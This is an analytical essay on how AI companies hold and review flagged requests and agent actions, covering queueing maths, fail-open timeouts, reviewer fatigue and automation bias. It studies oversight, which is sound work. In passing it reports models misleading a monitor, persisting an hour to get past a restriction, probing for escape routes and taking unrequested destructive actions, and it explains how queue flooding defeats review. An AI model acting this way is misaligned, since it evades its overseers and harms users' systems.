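Reducing C also improves the ratio. For example, users waiting for one of OpenAI's extra checks may see an option to retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model that does not use this kind of check. OpenAI's other safeguards still apply. This reduces C for users with simple questions, who lose very little by switching, but users who need the stronger model still have to wait.

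The 30-minute rule raises p. Suppose 10 of every 100 highest-priority alerts are real. If the teams paused every activity at once, they would stop nine good runs for each bad one. If they could first clear 80 of the 90 false alarms within half an hour, 20 alerts would remain, half of them real, and the required ratio would fall from 9:1 to 1:1. However, the ten real cases would continue for that half hour. That might be acceptable when agents are exploring a network, but it's too long when they are deleting files.

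All these alert figures are invented. CIOL reports that OpenAI has not published how often it has used Control Room to stop jobs, or how many of those stops followed false alerts, so outsiders cannot yet replace the invented figures with real ones.

### Who may lift the hold

The strictest arrangement is human-only release, where software can place a hold but only a person can lift it. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to publish such a rule for flagged requests or agent actions. Either company could apply one internally, and other laboratories may have one.

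The nearest equivalents concern agents. Anthropic's *Permission modes*, a guide to its coding agent Claude Code, lists actions that the agent does not approve automatically in any mode, although users can turn off the prompt for one dangerous type of deletion command in the most permissive mode. Customers can also write rules that forbid certain actions or require a prompt for them. These rules apply before the automated classifier evaluates the action, so the classifier cannot override them.

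Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve certain actions, such as sending code or passwords to an outside destination. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains that a user who wants such an action must leave automatic mode or run the command personally. This is close to human-only release, but the human is the user, who set the task and wants it finished, so the arrangement is much less effective at protecting other people from the user than at protecting the user from the agent.

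OpenAI has an even stricter block. When it blocks an end user's safety identifier after what it considers a high-confidence violation, it "cannot currently unblock" that identifier. This prevents software from releasing the user by mistake, but it also means reviewers can't correct a mistaken block.

For routine agent work, however, OpenAI and Anthropic now let a model grant many of the approvals that an agent's user used to give.

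People keep more control over whole models than over single requests. After the September incident, OpenAI suspended the training of its most capable models. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, it resumed on 1 October, after teams of AI agents had searched its research environments for ways out and staff had fixed the weaknesses the agents found. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a standing requirement for a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. An internal advisory group may review the company's conclusions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

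The company makes these decisions about a few models and can take days over them. Once a breach has happened, the reviewers also don't have to ask whether the flag was true, so they can concentrate on whether the repair is good enough. A reviewer with a flagged request usually has to settle both questions in minutes.

### The case for human-only release

The main argument for having a person decide is that an automated release check may share the errors of the system it is checking or the model it is judging. For example, Anthropic's monitor largely accepted Claude Mythos 5's repeated claim that it was in a simulation. A release check that read the same reasoning could have wrongly lifted a hold because of that claim. A person might have believed it too, but could have called the team that set up the exercise to check.

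OpenAI separates the agent that requests an action from the agent that approves it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, explain that an agent trained to complete tasks is under pressure to treat approval as another obstacle. A second agent that only judges the request lacks that incentive. But the two agents may still share blind spots, particularly if they come from the same family of models. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that testers found the reviewing agent had approved some commands it should not have, and they warn against relying on it to stop a model that is deliberately hiding its aims.

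There is also the problem of repeated tries. Suppose an automated check wrongly releases 2% of harmful requests and each try is independent. The chance that at least one of n tries gets through is

1 − 0.98^n

which is 18% for 10 tries and 64% for 50. A person might give up well before 50, but an agent need not. When OpenAI's earlier models met a restriction, they would stop and return to the user. The long-running model often kept trying, and in one evaluation it spent an hour before it got past the restriction.

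The 64% figure assumes that the tries are independent. If the check always gives the same request the same verdict, the chance is still 2% after 50 tries. Real checks probably fall between these two cases, since a model's verdict can vary with the wording and the surrounding conversation.

A human reviewer who wrongly releases 2% of harmful requests, judging each try afresh, also has a 64% chance of releasing at least one in 50 tries. A person who sees the same request for the fifth time will probably become suspicious, but software can count repeated tries too. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, and OpenAI's reviewing agent ends the run after repeated denials. If each independent try has a 2% chance of wrongful release, a limit of three tries keeps the total chance to about 6%, while a limit of twenty allows about 33%. Repeated tries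 are therefore a good reason to set a low limit, whether a person or software decides, but shared errors are a better reason to require a person.

Another advantage of letting only people release held requests is that a faulty update to the classifier cannot release them. The update may hold too many requests, but users will notice and complain. If software can lift holds, a faulty update might release harmful requests for weeks, and nobody who benefits will report it.

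### The case against it

The most obvious objection to blocking is the delay. An automated check can finish while the user waits, but a person may not be available until the next morning, and a researcher's cells may not survive that long. An agent meant to work overnight gets nothing more done that night if it stops at 11 p.m. to ask permission for a routine download.

Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Manual approval would have interrupted the user for 720 of these actions, while automated review did so for three. Most of the 720 were presumably harmless, so the user would have had to review hundreds of harmless actions to find a few worth stopping. The snapshot does not show how many bad actions the automated reviewer let through.

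Some users with legitimate requests don't return after a hold. They may abandon the question, switch to a competitor's model or choose a setting with fewer checks. OpenAI likewise concluded, from using a model to review its engineers' code, that people will bypass a system that is "slow, noisy, or cumbersome". It accepted slightly lower recall in exchange for fewer false alarms. That seems right for code review, because the model's reviews are useless if engineers ignore them. The argument is less persuasive for biological requests, where the people most eager to avoid the check may be the ones it is meant to catch.

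Letting only people release held requests also costs much more than it first appears to, because the second stage of a cascade releases requests automatically. In the example of 10 million daily requests, suppose the company holds each request as soon as the first-stage detector flags it, and only people may lift the hold. The second-stage model can then no longer dismiss any flags, so the company again needs 140 reviewers instead of four.

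The company could keep the four reviewers by starting the hold only after the costlier model confirms the flag. It could then truthfully claim that no software lifts a hold. But the five harmful requests a day that the model wrongly dismisses would still go through. A published rule that only a person can lift a hold would mean little unless it also specified which flag starts the hold.

A backlog can undermine the rule even when the company follows it exactly. A reviewer with hundreds of held requests to clear, most of them harmless, has a strong incentive to clear them quickly, and approval can become a habit, as Anthropic suspects it has for many users of its coding agent. If reviewers release nearly everything without reading it, requests are still delayed but the company loses most of the protection. Software that at least examines every request might have worked better.

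A company could instead require a person to approve the release of only the most seriously flagged requests and let software release the rest. If one in 20 of the detector's flags were serious, people would have about 505 requests to read each day, or 42 hours of work split among seven reviewers. That seems a better use of reviewers than either extreme, since holding a request should prevent the most harm in that group. But software would have to decide which flags were serious, and a harmful request that it ranked too low could still go through without a person seeing it.

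## Reviewer capacity, queues and waiting time

The seven reviewers have just enough time for their 505 requests a day at 5 minutes each, but they would fall further and further behind because requests arrive unevenly and some take much longer.

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, expresses the balance between work and reviewers' time as a condition for substantive review:

V × L ≤ C

Here V is the number of items that need review in a given period, L is the reviewer time each item needs, and C is the reviewer time available. Naito writes about patent offices, courts and scientific journals, and calls the condition an uncalibrated hypothesis. The arithmetic is hard to dispute, since a reviewer with eight hours available can't do ten hours of careful reading. The difficulty is choosing L, because a company can always meet the condition by deciding that 2 minutes per item is enough.

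L also covers more than reading. Naito divides it into triage (working out what kind of statement this is and which standard applies), judgment, and response. For a flagged request, the response might mean writing the record and warning the user. If a reviewer spends 3 of the 5 minutes reading and 2 on the rest, a tool that halves the reading time raises output from 12 items an hour to about 17. Output would reach 24 only if the tool halved all of L.

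When V × L exceeds C, reviewers either leave some items unreviewed or give each item less attention. The organisation may not notice, because it learns only of the errors its reviewers catch. If they catch a smaller share, the number of known errors can stay flat while the number of missed errors rises.

### Why queues grow before capacity is reached

Dividing V × L by C gives the utilisation, the arriving work as a share of what reviewers can do in the same time. Suppose one reviewer clears 12 flagged items an hour on average and λ items an hour arrive at random. In the simplest standard model of a queue, the mean time from an item's arrival to the decision, in hours, is

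W = 1/(12 − λ)

| Arrivals per hour | Utilisation | Mean time to a decision | Mean number waiting or under review | Undecided after an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 10 minutes | 1 | 0.2% |
| 9 | 75% | 20 minutes | 3 | 5% |
| 11 | 92% | 1 hour | 11 | 37% |
| 11.5 | 96% | 2 hours | 23 | 61% |

The reviewer can keep up at every arrival rate in the table, but the last increase of half an item an hour doubles the mean time. This happens because a reviewer can't save idle minutes for when several items arrive together. When 11 items arrive an hour, the reviewer reduces a backlog by only one item an hour on average, so eight extra items from a busy hour take about eight hours to clear, compared with less than three hours when 9 arrive an hour.

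The model assumes that items arrive independently at a steady average rate and that review times vary widely around a mean of 5 minutes (following an exponential distribution). It also assumes that one reviewer takes the items in order, never stops and never speeds up. Finally, it assumes that every item stays in the queue until it is reviewed and that the queue has had time to settle, which can take days when the reviewer is nearly at capacity.

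Some of these assumptions make the waits look too long. If every review took exactly 5 minutes, the mean time with 11 requests arriving an hour would be about 33 minutes instead of an hour. Others make the waits look too short, because requests also arrive at night, when nobody is reviewing them, and a new way of tricking a model can bring hundreds at once. Organisations with large queues therefore simulate them. *QUEST* (2021) describes Facebook's content moderation system, which treats posts as incoming calls and reviewers as call-centre agents. Forecasting staffing needs is one of the system's challenges.

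The assumption of a single reviewer matters most. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for governing AI agents, uses a version of the model in which several reviewers share one queue. If seven reviewers who can each clear 12 items an hour share a queue that receives 77 items an hour, their utilisation is 92%, the same as for one reviewer who receives 11. But the mean time to a decision is about 12 minutes instead of an hour, because an item waits only if all seven are busy. This reduction depends on every reviewer being able to judge every item, so if only one of them is a virologist, questions about viruses still have to wait for that person.

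### What a one-hour timeout would do

Suppose the company holds each flagged item for an hour and then lets it through if nobody has decided, so that the hold fails open. The share of items that take longer than t hours is

e^(−(12 − λ)t)

which gives the last column of the table when t is 1. With a single reviewer, about 5% of items would go through undecided at 9 an hour and 37% at 11.

These figures assume that expired items keep their place in the queue because the company still wants a person to look at what it has let through. If expired items leave at once, everything behind them moves up and the shares fall to about 1% and 5%, but nobody ever reads the expired items. If 15 items an hour arrived, more than the reviewer could handle, about 21% would go through unread with expired items leaving the queue. If they stayed, the backlog would grow until nearly every item expired before its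 turn.

A fail-open timeout also lets an attacker get past the reviewer by flooding the queue. If expired items keep their place in the queue, two extra flagged items an hour are enough to raise the share that time out from 5% to 37%. The extra items can be harmless, as long as they trigger the classifier. If the hold fails closed, the same flood keeps legitimate users waiting but releases no unreviewed requests.

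### What overloaded organisations do

If an organisation's only reviewer receives 15 items an hour and clears 12, something has to change, and the easiest change is to spend less time on each item. At 4 minutes each, the reviewer would clear 15 an hour and still have no slack. Reducing the mean time to a decision to an hour would require clearing 16 an hour, or one every 3 minutes 45 seconds. Waiting times would then look fine, but the decisions would be worse, and few organisations measure the quality of decisions as closely as waiting times.

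Raising the threshold for a flag also shortens the queue, but some harmful items are then never seen by a person. Reading a random sample also leaves harmful items unread. If the reviewer reads 11 of every 15 items, chosen at random, about 27% of the harmful ones go unread. Skipping the 27% of items with the lowest risk scores should miss fewer, provided the scores predict harm better than chance. But a random sample lets the organisation estimate what is in the items it didn't read, so it makes sense to choose most items by risk score and a small share at random.

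Reviewers can catch more by reading fewer items. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which sending people only selected cases raised the detection rate by about 15% compared with having them oversee everything, with false positives held at 1%. Its explanation is that reviewing everything appears to treat all cases equally but leaves less scrutiny for each one.

Hiring avoids these losses but looks wasteful. At 15 items an hour, a second reviewer would cut the mean time to a decision to about 8 minutes, but each reviewer would be idle for more than a third of the day. A manager who fills that idle time with other work will make the queue grow again.

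Naito mainly argues that hiring can't keep up for long either. If the work grows by a fixed percentage each year while the team grows by a fixed number of people, the work eventually exceeds the team's capacity, however large the team was at the start. If the work grows by 30% a year, doubling a team of fixed size delays that point by only 2.6 years. Even a permanent 95% cut in the work delays it by only 11.4 years, whereas halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time remaining.

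The mathematics is right, but it depends on hiring being slower than growth. A patent office with a fixed budget probably can't increase its staff by 30% a year, but an AI company whose revenue grows with its traffic might, at least for a few years. The company can also improve its classifiers so that they flag a smaller share of harmless requests. The argument is strongest where work arrives in sudden jumps. Naito reports that the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, a surge that the trade press linked to drafting with AI. That was about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and no office can train enough examiners in a month to match such an increase.

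### Patent examiners with less time

Patent offices also provide good evidence on what happens when reviewers get less time per item. *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2014) studied 1.4 million applications to the US Patent Office and about 9,000 examiners. The office allots examiners fewer hours per application after each promotion. For an application in artificial intelligence, an examiner at grade GS-7 had 45.1 hours and one at GS-14 had 23.4.

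Senior examiners may differ from junior ones in many ways besides their allotted time, so the study followed the same examiners as they were promoted. Their grant rates rose with every promotion. In the main estimate, an examiner's grant rate was 19 percentage points higher at GS-14 than at GS-7, though in other estimates the rise was as small as 9 points. The office granted 68% of applications overall.

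With less time, the examiners also searched less for earlier inventions and were less likely to reject an application as obvious. Such rejections take especially long because the examiner usually has to combine several earlier documents to show that the invention adds little.

Grant rates jumped when an examiner reached GS-14 and then fell over the following years. This pattern doesn't fit well with the idea that experienced examiners are better at recognising good inventions, or that they grow lax with age. Rates also rose at earlier promotions that left supervision unchanged, so the lighter supervision that comes with the last two promotions could raise grant rates but is unlikely to explain all of the increase.

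The evidence that the additional patents were less often valid is weaker. Their owners renewed them less often and later patents generally cited them less, so Frakes and Wasserman infer that they were of below-average quality. But renewals and citations also depend on commercial success, and a valid patent can have no commercial value.

How far this carries over to flagged requests depends on the default decision. A US examiner who can't set out a reason for rejecting an application has to grant it, so a lack of time leads to more grants. A reviewer who is allowed to leave a hold in place without explanation could make the opposite mistake and refuse the vaccine researcher. The study is good evidence that time pressure changes decisions, but the direction of the change probably depends on which decision takes less work. The time scales also differ, since a patent examiner spends 19 hours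 on an average application and the reviewer in the example spends 5 minutes.

A policy brief from The Hamilton Project (2023) sets out Frakes and Wasserman's proposal to give patent examiners, particularly senior ones, more time and to limit repeat applications. The two measures need to be combined because more time per application would lengthen the backlog unless the number of applications fell or the office hired more examiners.

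### A company that doubled its output of code

In the patent study, the employer deliberately cut the reviewers' time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a mid-sized software firm where the amount of work to review grew instead. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect.

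The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The study estimated AI's effect on output by comparing the change in each developer's output after they started using AI tools with the change among colleagues whose use had stayed the same. It had no comparison group for code review, so its code review figures describe one company's experience and don't isolate a cause.

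| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 1 | 3.1 |
| Developers acting as reviewers | 1 | 1.5 |
| Pull requests per reviewer | 1 | 2.0 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a comment written by a reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share that software reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The first three rows show growth relative to early 2025. Taken together, the figures imply that the number of pull requests with a reviewer's comment rose about 1.7 times, not much more than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer went on commenting on about three a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. So the amount of careful review per person seems to have stayed about the same, and the additional work went elsewhere. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. (Some silent approvals may have followed a careful reading, which the records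 can't show.)

The waiting times are misleading unless changes that received a substantive human review are separated from those that did not. The time within which 90% of all changes were finished rose to about 66 hours in 2025 and then fell. For changes that received a substantive human review, the same measure rose from about 63 hours to a peak of about 114, and was still around 73 in 2026. The overall figure fell because more changes skipped the slower queue for human review. A company that reports only the average wait for flagged requests could show the same improvement by letting software decide more of them.

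The share of the company's changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and AI-written changes were not followed by disproportionately many bug fixes. He and his colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that such measures miss security flaws and code that will be hard to maintain. Much of the earlier review may have been unnecessary.

Applying conclusions about code review to flagged requests would be risky. Most code changes come from colleagues who are trying to help, while flagged requests come disproportionately from people who may not be. A bad code change also usually causes a visible fault eventually, but no similar signal alerts reviewers to a harmful answer about a virus.

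### Putting urgent cases first

Reordering the queue requires almost no extra resources. Suppose one of the 11 items that arrive each hour is urgent, and the single reviewer always takes it next after finishing the current item. The mean time to a decision falls from 60 minutes to 10 for urgent items and rises from 60 to 65 for the others. But if staff mark 10 of the 11 as urgent, the mean time is 33 minutes for those 10 and more than five and a half hours for the other one.

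Severity alone is a poor guide to urgency. A held answer about a dangerous virus may be the most serious item in the queue, but the hold is already preventing the harm, so waiting delays the researcher without endangering the public. An agent that keeps running during review can do more damage every minute. Reviewers should usually take the running agent first, even if the worst it can do is much less serious.

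*SARC* compares the expected wait with the "reversibility window", the time before an action becomes harder or more expensive to undo. If an agent deletes a folder and the system overwrites the backups at midnight, a reviewer who rejects the deletion at 9 a.m. the next day can't restore the folder. When the wait is longer than the window, *SARC* offers four options: add reviewers, send them fewer kinds of action, block that kind of action, or refuse by default. The last two protect against harm but also stop legitimate actions, so they suit actions that users rarely need.

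The order of review should depend on review time as well as harm. A classic scheduling rule ranks cases by the cost of an hour's wait divided by the time the review takes. For example, leaving one agent running might cost $600 an hour and its case might take 20 minutes to review, while another might cost $200 an hour and take 5 minutes. The reviewer should start with the second, because its hourly cost is $40 per minute of review, compared with $30 for the first.

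In practice, the harm caused by delay is uncertain and changes over time. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (2025) studies this problem for social media, where the harm of leaving a post online depends on how many people will see it. AI companies face a similar problem with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. A jailbreak may matter little on the day someone invents it and a great deal once it has spread. A reviewer's queue needs re-ranking as new information arrives, because a score assigned when an item is flagged can be badly out of date by the time anyone reads it.

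### Limits on a reviewer's load

Reordering the queue does not help if reviewers rush every item. Naito proposes capping total review time, for example at 100 hours a week across a team, and carrying unfinished items over to the next week. An item counts as finished only when someone has reviewed it to the required depth. To set the cap, the organisation would plot reviewers' daily workload against their error rates for each type of task and stay below the point where errors start to rise. It would then check the cap from time to time by secretly placing known bad items in the queue (seeded tests).

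*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) gives another reason to limit how many items reviewers receive. It models reviewers who become less reliable with each item, and in the model safety is highest when the software sends them only some of the risky actions. The data on the actions are real but the reviewers are simulated, so the result depends on how quickly they are assumed to tire. A company can't use it to decide whether the right number is 50 items a day or 200.

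A cap on reviewers' workload protects the quality of review but does not limit waiting time. If more requests keep arriving each week than the cap allows, the backlog grows without limit. The cap does make the shortage of review capacity visible, because the excess requests accumulate in the queue instead of being decided in a hurry, and someone then has to decide what to do with them.

The length of the queue can help determine which items go to human reviewers. In mid-2023, Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month, or 4 million posts per reviewer, so the choice of which posts they see matters a great deal. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) argues against the usual fixed thresholds, which overload reviewers at busy times and leave them idle at quiet ones. Its method estimates the harm of relying on the software's decision and sends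 a post to a reviewer only if that harm outweighs the harm of the extra delay, which is estimated from the number of similar posts already waiting. In simulations, this method did substantially better than rules that ignored the queue.

The method assumes that human reviewers always find the right answer, and it does not account for people who deliberately overload the system. An attacker who floods the queue with borderline requests would raise the threshold for sending anything to a person, and the software would then decide on the attacker's real request without human review. A company could guard against this by reserving some reviewers for the most severe flags, however long the queue is.

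### Slowing the source

A company that runs the agents itself can also pause them when the queue gets long. Suppose agents that produce 11 flagged actions an hour pause whenever six are waiting or under review, and resume when the reviewer finishes one. The mean time to a decision falls from 60 minutes to 16, and the share of actions that wait more than an hour falls from 37% to about 0.4%. In exchange, the agents are paused about 11% of the time. That seems a very good trade for most work, and no change to the order of the queue reduces waiting nearly as much.

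*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the possible failures of systems with many agents. Agents that work through the night can fill a queue long before a reviewer arrives in the morning. Pausing agents prevents this, and pausing the least important ones first would leave room in the queue for those whose work can't wait.

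*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a less drastic measure than a full stop. The rules that authorise an agent would limit how often it may need a person's decision, and too many such cases would narrow what the agent is allowed to do or require a second approver. Narrowing the agent's scope reduces the number of cases that reach reviewers. Requiring a second approver doubles the reviews for each item when reviewers are already overloaded, so it makes sense only if the second person comes from a team with time to spare.

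Under that proposal, the agent can't suppress a case or bypass the check. The people who run the agents need a similar restriction. A team whose agents keep pausing has as much reason to loosen the rules that flag them as to make them behave better, so someone outside the team should control those rules.

A company can't pause requests from the public, but it can limit how many flagged requests each user may send, which is close to what Naito recommends for patent offices and journals. In Naito's simulations, a limit on submissions was the most robust part of the design, although the results depend on assumed growth rates. Such a limit works only if users can't open more accounts to get around it, which is one argument for verifying identities. Users may also put more into each request. A biologist limited to ten flagged requests a day could combine thirty questions into ten long messages.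 This would reduce V but raise L, and reviewers might have as much to read as before.

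## Attention, fatigue and deference to the machine

Reviewers will miss some harmful items even when they have plenty of time for each one. People tend to attribute these misses to "fatigue", a word that covers at least four effects with different causes. A remedy for one effect can be useless against another. For example, a break can restore a tired reviewer's attention, but it won't make anyone take an alarm seriously after 99 false ones.

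| Effect | What brings it on | What the reviewer does |
|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement | A long watch | Notices fewer harmful items as time passes |
| Low-prevalence effect | Harmful items are rare | Looks, but concludes too readily that nothing is wrong |
| Alert fatigue | Most alerts prove false | Stops looking, or turns the alerts off |
| Automation bias | Software offers a judgement | Accepts it without enough checking |

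### Mackworth's clock

In 1943 Norman Mackworth began studying why British radar operators were missing German submarines. In his laboratory version of their job, observers watched a clock hand that moved in regular steps and had to report its occasional double jumps. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes a steep drop in detections, of about 10%, during the first 30 minutes of a two-hour watch, followed by a slower decline.

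*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that a half-hour break restored observers' performance. Telling them how well they were doing also helped, but urging them to pay more attention had no effect.

Psychologists still disagree about what declines. Many of them use signal detection theory, which separates sensitivity (how well someone can tell a target from a non-target) from the criterion (how much evidence they want before reporting one). An observer with a stricter criterion misses more targets but raises fewer false alarms. Of two studies published in 1963, one found a stricter criterion and the other found a loss of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate suggest another possibility: observers sometimes stop watching altogether. In the data, this looks much like a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity.

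The half-hour figure may not apply to people who read flagged conversations. Mackworth's signal vanished in a moment, whereas a conversation stays on the screen until the reviewer decides. Critics also pointed out decades ago that realistic simulations of radar and sonar search often did not show the pattern he found. His experiment more closely resembles the task of a user who watches an agent's log scroll past for two hours and is supposed to stop the agent at the right moment.

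### When harmful items are rare

In a simulated baggage check, Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues reduced the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1%, and the share of targets that searchers missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that in real screening the image stays up until the screener moves on, so a fleeting signal can't explain this kind of miss.

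Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found a large shift in the criterion and no reliable change in sensitivity, so people seem to see as well as before but demand more evidence. Radiologists and security officers showed no clear advantage over novices. The size of the shift is less certain than its direction, because smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can indicate publication bias.

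A stricter criterion can make a reviewer look better. Sensitivity, written d′, is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of targets the person reports, F is the share of non-targets they wrongly report, and z converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose F is 5% when half the items are targets. With 7% of targets missed, d′ is about 3.1. If misses rise to 30% and d′ stays the same, F falls to about 0.5%. A manager who tracks only wrongful refusals would see them fall by nine-tenths while the reviewer misses four times as many harmful requests.

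The share of targets a reviewer sees equals the precision of the flags. In the example of 10 million daily requests, about 1% of the items flagged by the first detector would be harmful, the same share as in Wolfe's hardest condition. After the second model's check, 32% of the items reviewers read would be harmful. Better filtering might therefore improve each reviewer's accuracy as well as shorten the queue, although the figures from suitcase searches probably won't carry over exactly to conversations.

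Rarity can also lead to false alarms. In some sorting tasks, people who get no feedback start counting borderline cases as members of a category as real members become rare. A reviewer who seldom learns whether a decision was right might likewise begin to see ordinary virology questions as suspicious. But Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every item was associated with a larger shift towards answering "nothing there", presumably because it kept confirming that targets were scarce. Feedback kept Mackworth's observers alert, but it could also make a reviewer miss more harmful requests when these are rare.

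### Alerts that are usually wrong

With the first detector alone, reviewers would read for about eight and a half hours to find each harmful request. With the second model's check added, they would read for about 16 minutes. Reviewers who have only the first detector soon learn that the next flag is probably a false alarm, and may stop reading it properly, which is known as alert fatigue. It differs from the low-prevalence effect because the reviewers have lost trust in the alert itself, with some reason.

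The classic setting is hospital prescribing software, which warns doctors about allergies and drug interactions. Doctors override many of these warnings, but the override rate is hard to interpret, since a doctor may rightly dismiss a warning about two drugs that a patient has taken together for years. It matters more whether doctors override warnings about dangerous combinations as readily as trivial ones, and whether they override more often as warnings repeat. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) proposes tracking how acceptance rates shift with fatigue, citing a clinical study of workload and repeated alerts by Ancker and colleagues (2017).

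Users of coding agents can switch off permission prompts as well as ignore them. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Almost all of these rules were broad enough to allow practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips all permission checks. Some of those users may have been working in a sealed environment where little could go wrong, but the rest turned off the prompts because they came too often.

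### Deferring to the software

Alert fatigue makes people disregard the software's warnings, while automation bias makes them accept its judgements. In a queue of flagged requests, a reviewer with automation bias would leave the vaccine researcher blocked, assuming that the classifier was right. A user with the same bias would approve an agent's action because the agent seems competent.

In a related effect, anchoring, people see the software's answer before forming their own and then stay close to it. People also judge by appearances. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took ChatGPT's fluent style, or the presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. Experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

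Anthropic published a large experiment in August 2026 on how well people check an agent's actions. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew was a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. (Approving it ran nothing dangerous.) The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands, and Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same ones. The published totals imply this breakdown:

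| | Software blocked | Software allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The 1,053 testers caught about 15% of the commands that the software blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the testers and the software tended to miss the same commands. Using both would have caught only 943 commands, compared with 937 for the software alone.

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop could reflect fatigue, but testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. The study also doesn't separate the four effects, because the dangerous command was rare, followed many harmless prompts, came from a machine, and sometimes appeared late in the session. Isolating automation bias would require a comparison group that saw the same commands from a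 person.

The testers weren't working on their own code either, so they had less to lose than a developer whose database was at risk. Anthropic was also using the results to justify making automated review the default. Still, 13.6% is so low that real users could catch three times as many dangerous commands and still miss most of them.

### What a 93% approval rate can prove

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of approval prompts, and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The company's August post reports 97%. Commentators often treat such numbers as proof that nobody reads the prompts.

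High approval rates don't prove that users are careless. If 1 in 100 prompts is dangerous, a perfect reviewer who refused only those would approve 99%, which is more than real users do. The approval rate also barely changes with how well users catch dangerous prompts. At the same 1 in 100, users who went from catching 13.6% of them to catching all of them would lower their approval rate by less than one percentage point, because nearly everything they approve is harmless.

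Planted commands are more informative because the investigator knows the right answer. Knowing how long users spend on each prompt would also help. Mitchell and colleagues suggest treating it as a warning sign if review time falls while approvals stay constant, or doesn't rise when the agent's work gets more complex. A company could also have someone else re-read a random sample of approved actions, and check whether refusals are concentrated among risky actions.

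Some data suggest that users do read when there is something worth reading. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan gives people more to disagree with, and many of those rejections probably have nothing to do with safety, but they show that the same users haven't given up on reviewing.

Experienced users also seem to supervise differently. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, summarises another Anthropic study in which people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent approve everything about 20% of the time, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. But the experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. They may have stopped checking each step and started watching for trouble, which can work well for a slow mistake in a draft but can't stop a deletion that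 takes a second.

Evidence about actual harm suggests that manual review is weak. Among Claude Code sessions that Anthropic's safety software had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action, such as deleting rows from a live database, that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. This isn't conclusive, because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a model graded the harm.

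This does not make the software a substitute for a careful person. In an earlier test on 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped its instructions, the automated reviewer missed 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented. Anthropic concedes that switching to it is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, and the disagreement is mainly about how many people do so.

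### Does supervising agents erode the skill it needs?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi claim that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that reviewers gradually lose their judgement. This would be more worrying than the problem discussed so far, which is people not using their judgement.

They argue that someone has to supervise an agent while it works, because nobody can test it on everything it might do. That person needs to know the task, follow what the agent is doing and think critically about its next step. But an agent is useful because it spares people this work. The more it does, the less practice its user gets, and the less prepared they are when it fails. Lisanne Bainbridge described the same problem in 1983 as an irony of automation.

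Mitchell and her colleagues also describe a feedback loop. Developers may treat user approval as a sign of success when they train or evaluate a model. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could reward confident-sounding summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which would make later users even less likely to look closely.

The cited evidence is good for parts of this argument. Decades of research on automation support the idea that people who only monitor a system lose track of what it is doing, and the studies of developers show experienced people relying on shortcuts. But a developer who accepts a plan without checking it may still be able to check it. To show that the ability itself has declined, researchers would need to test the same people without AI help before and after months of supervising agents, and compare them with colleagues who had done the work themselves.

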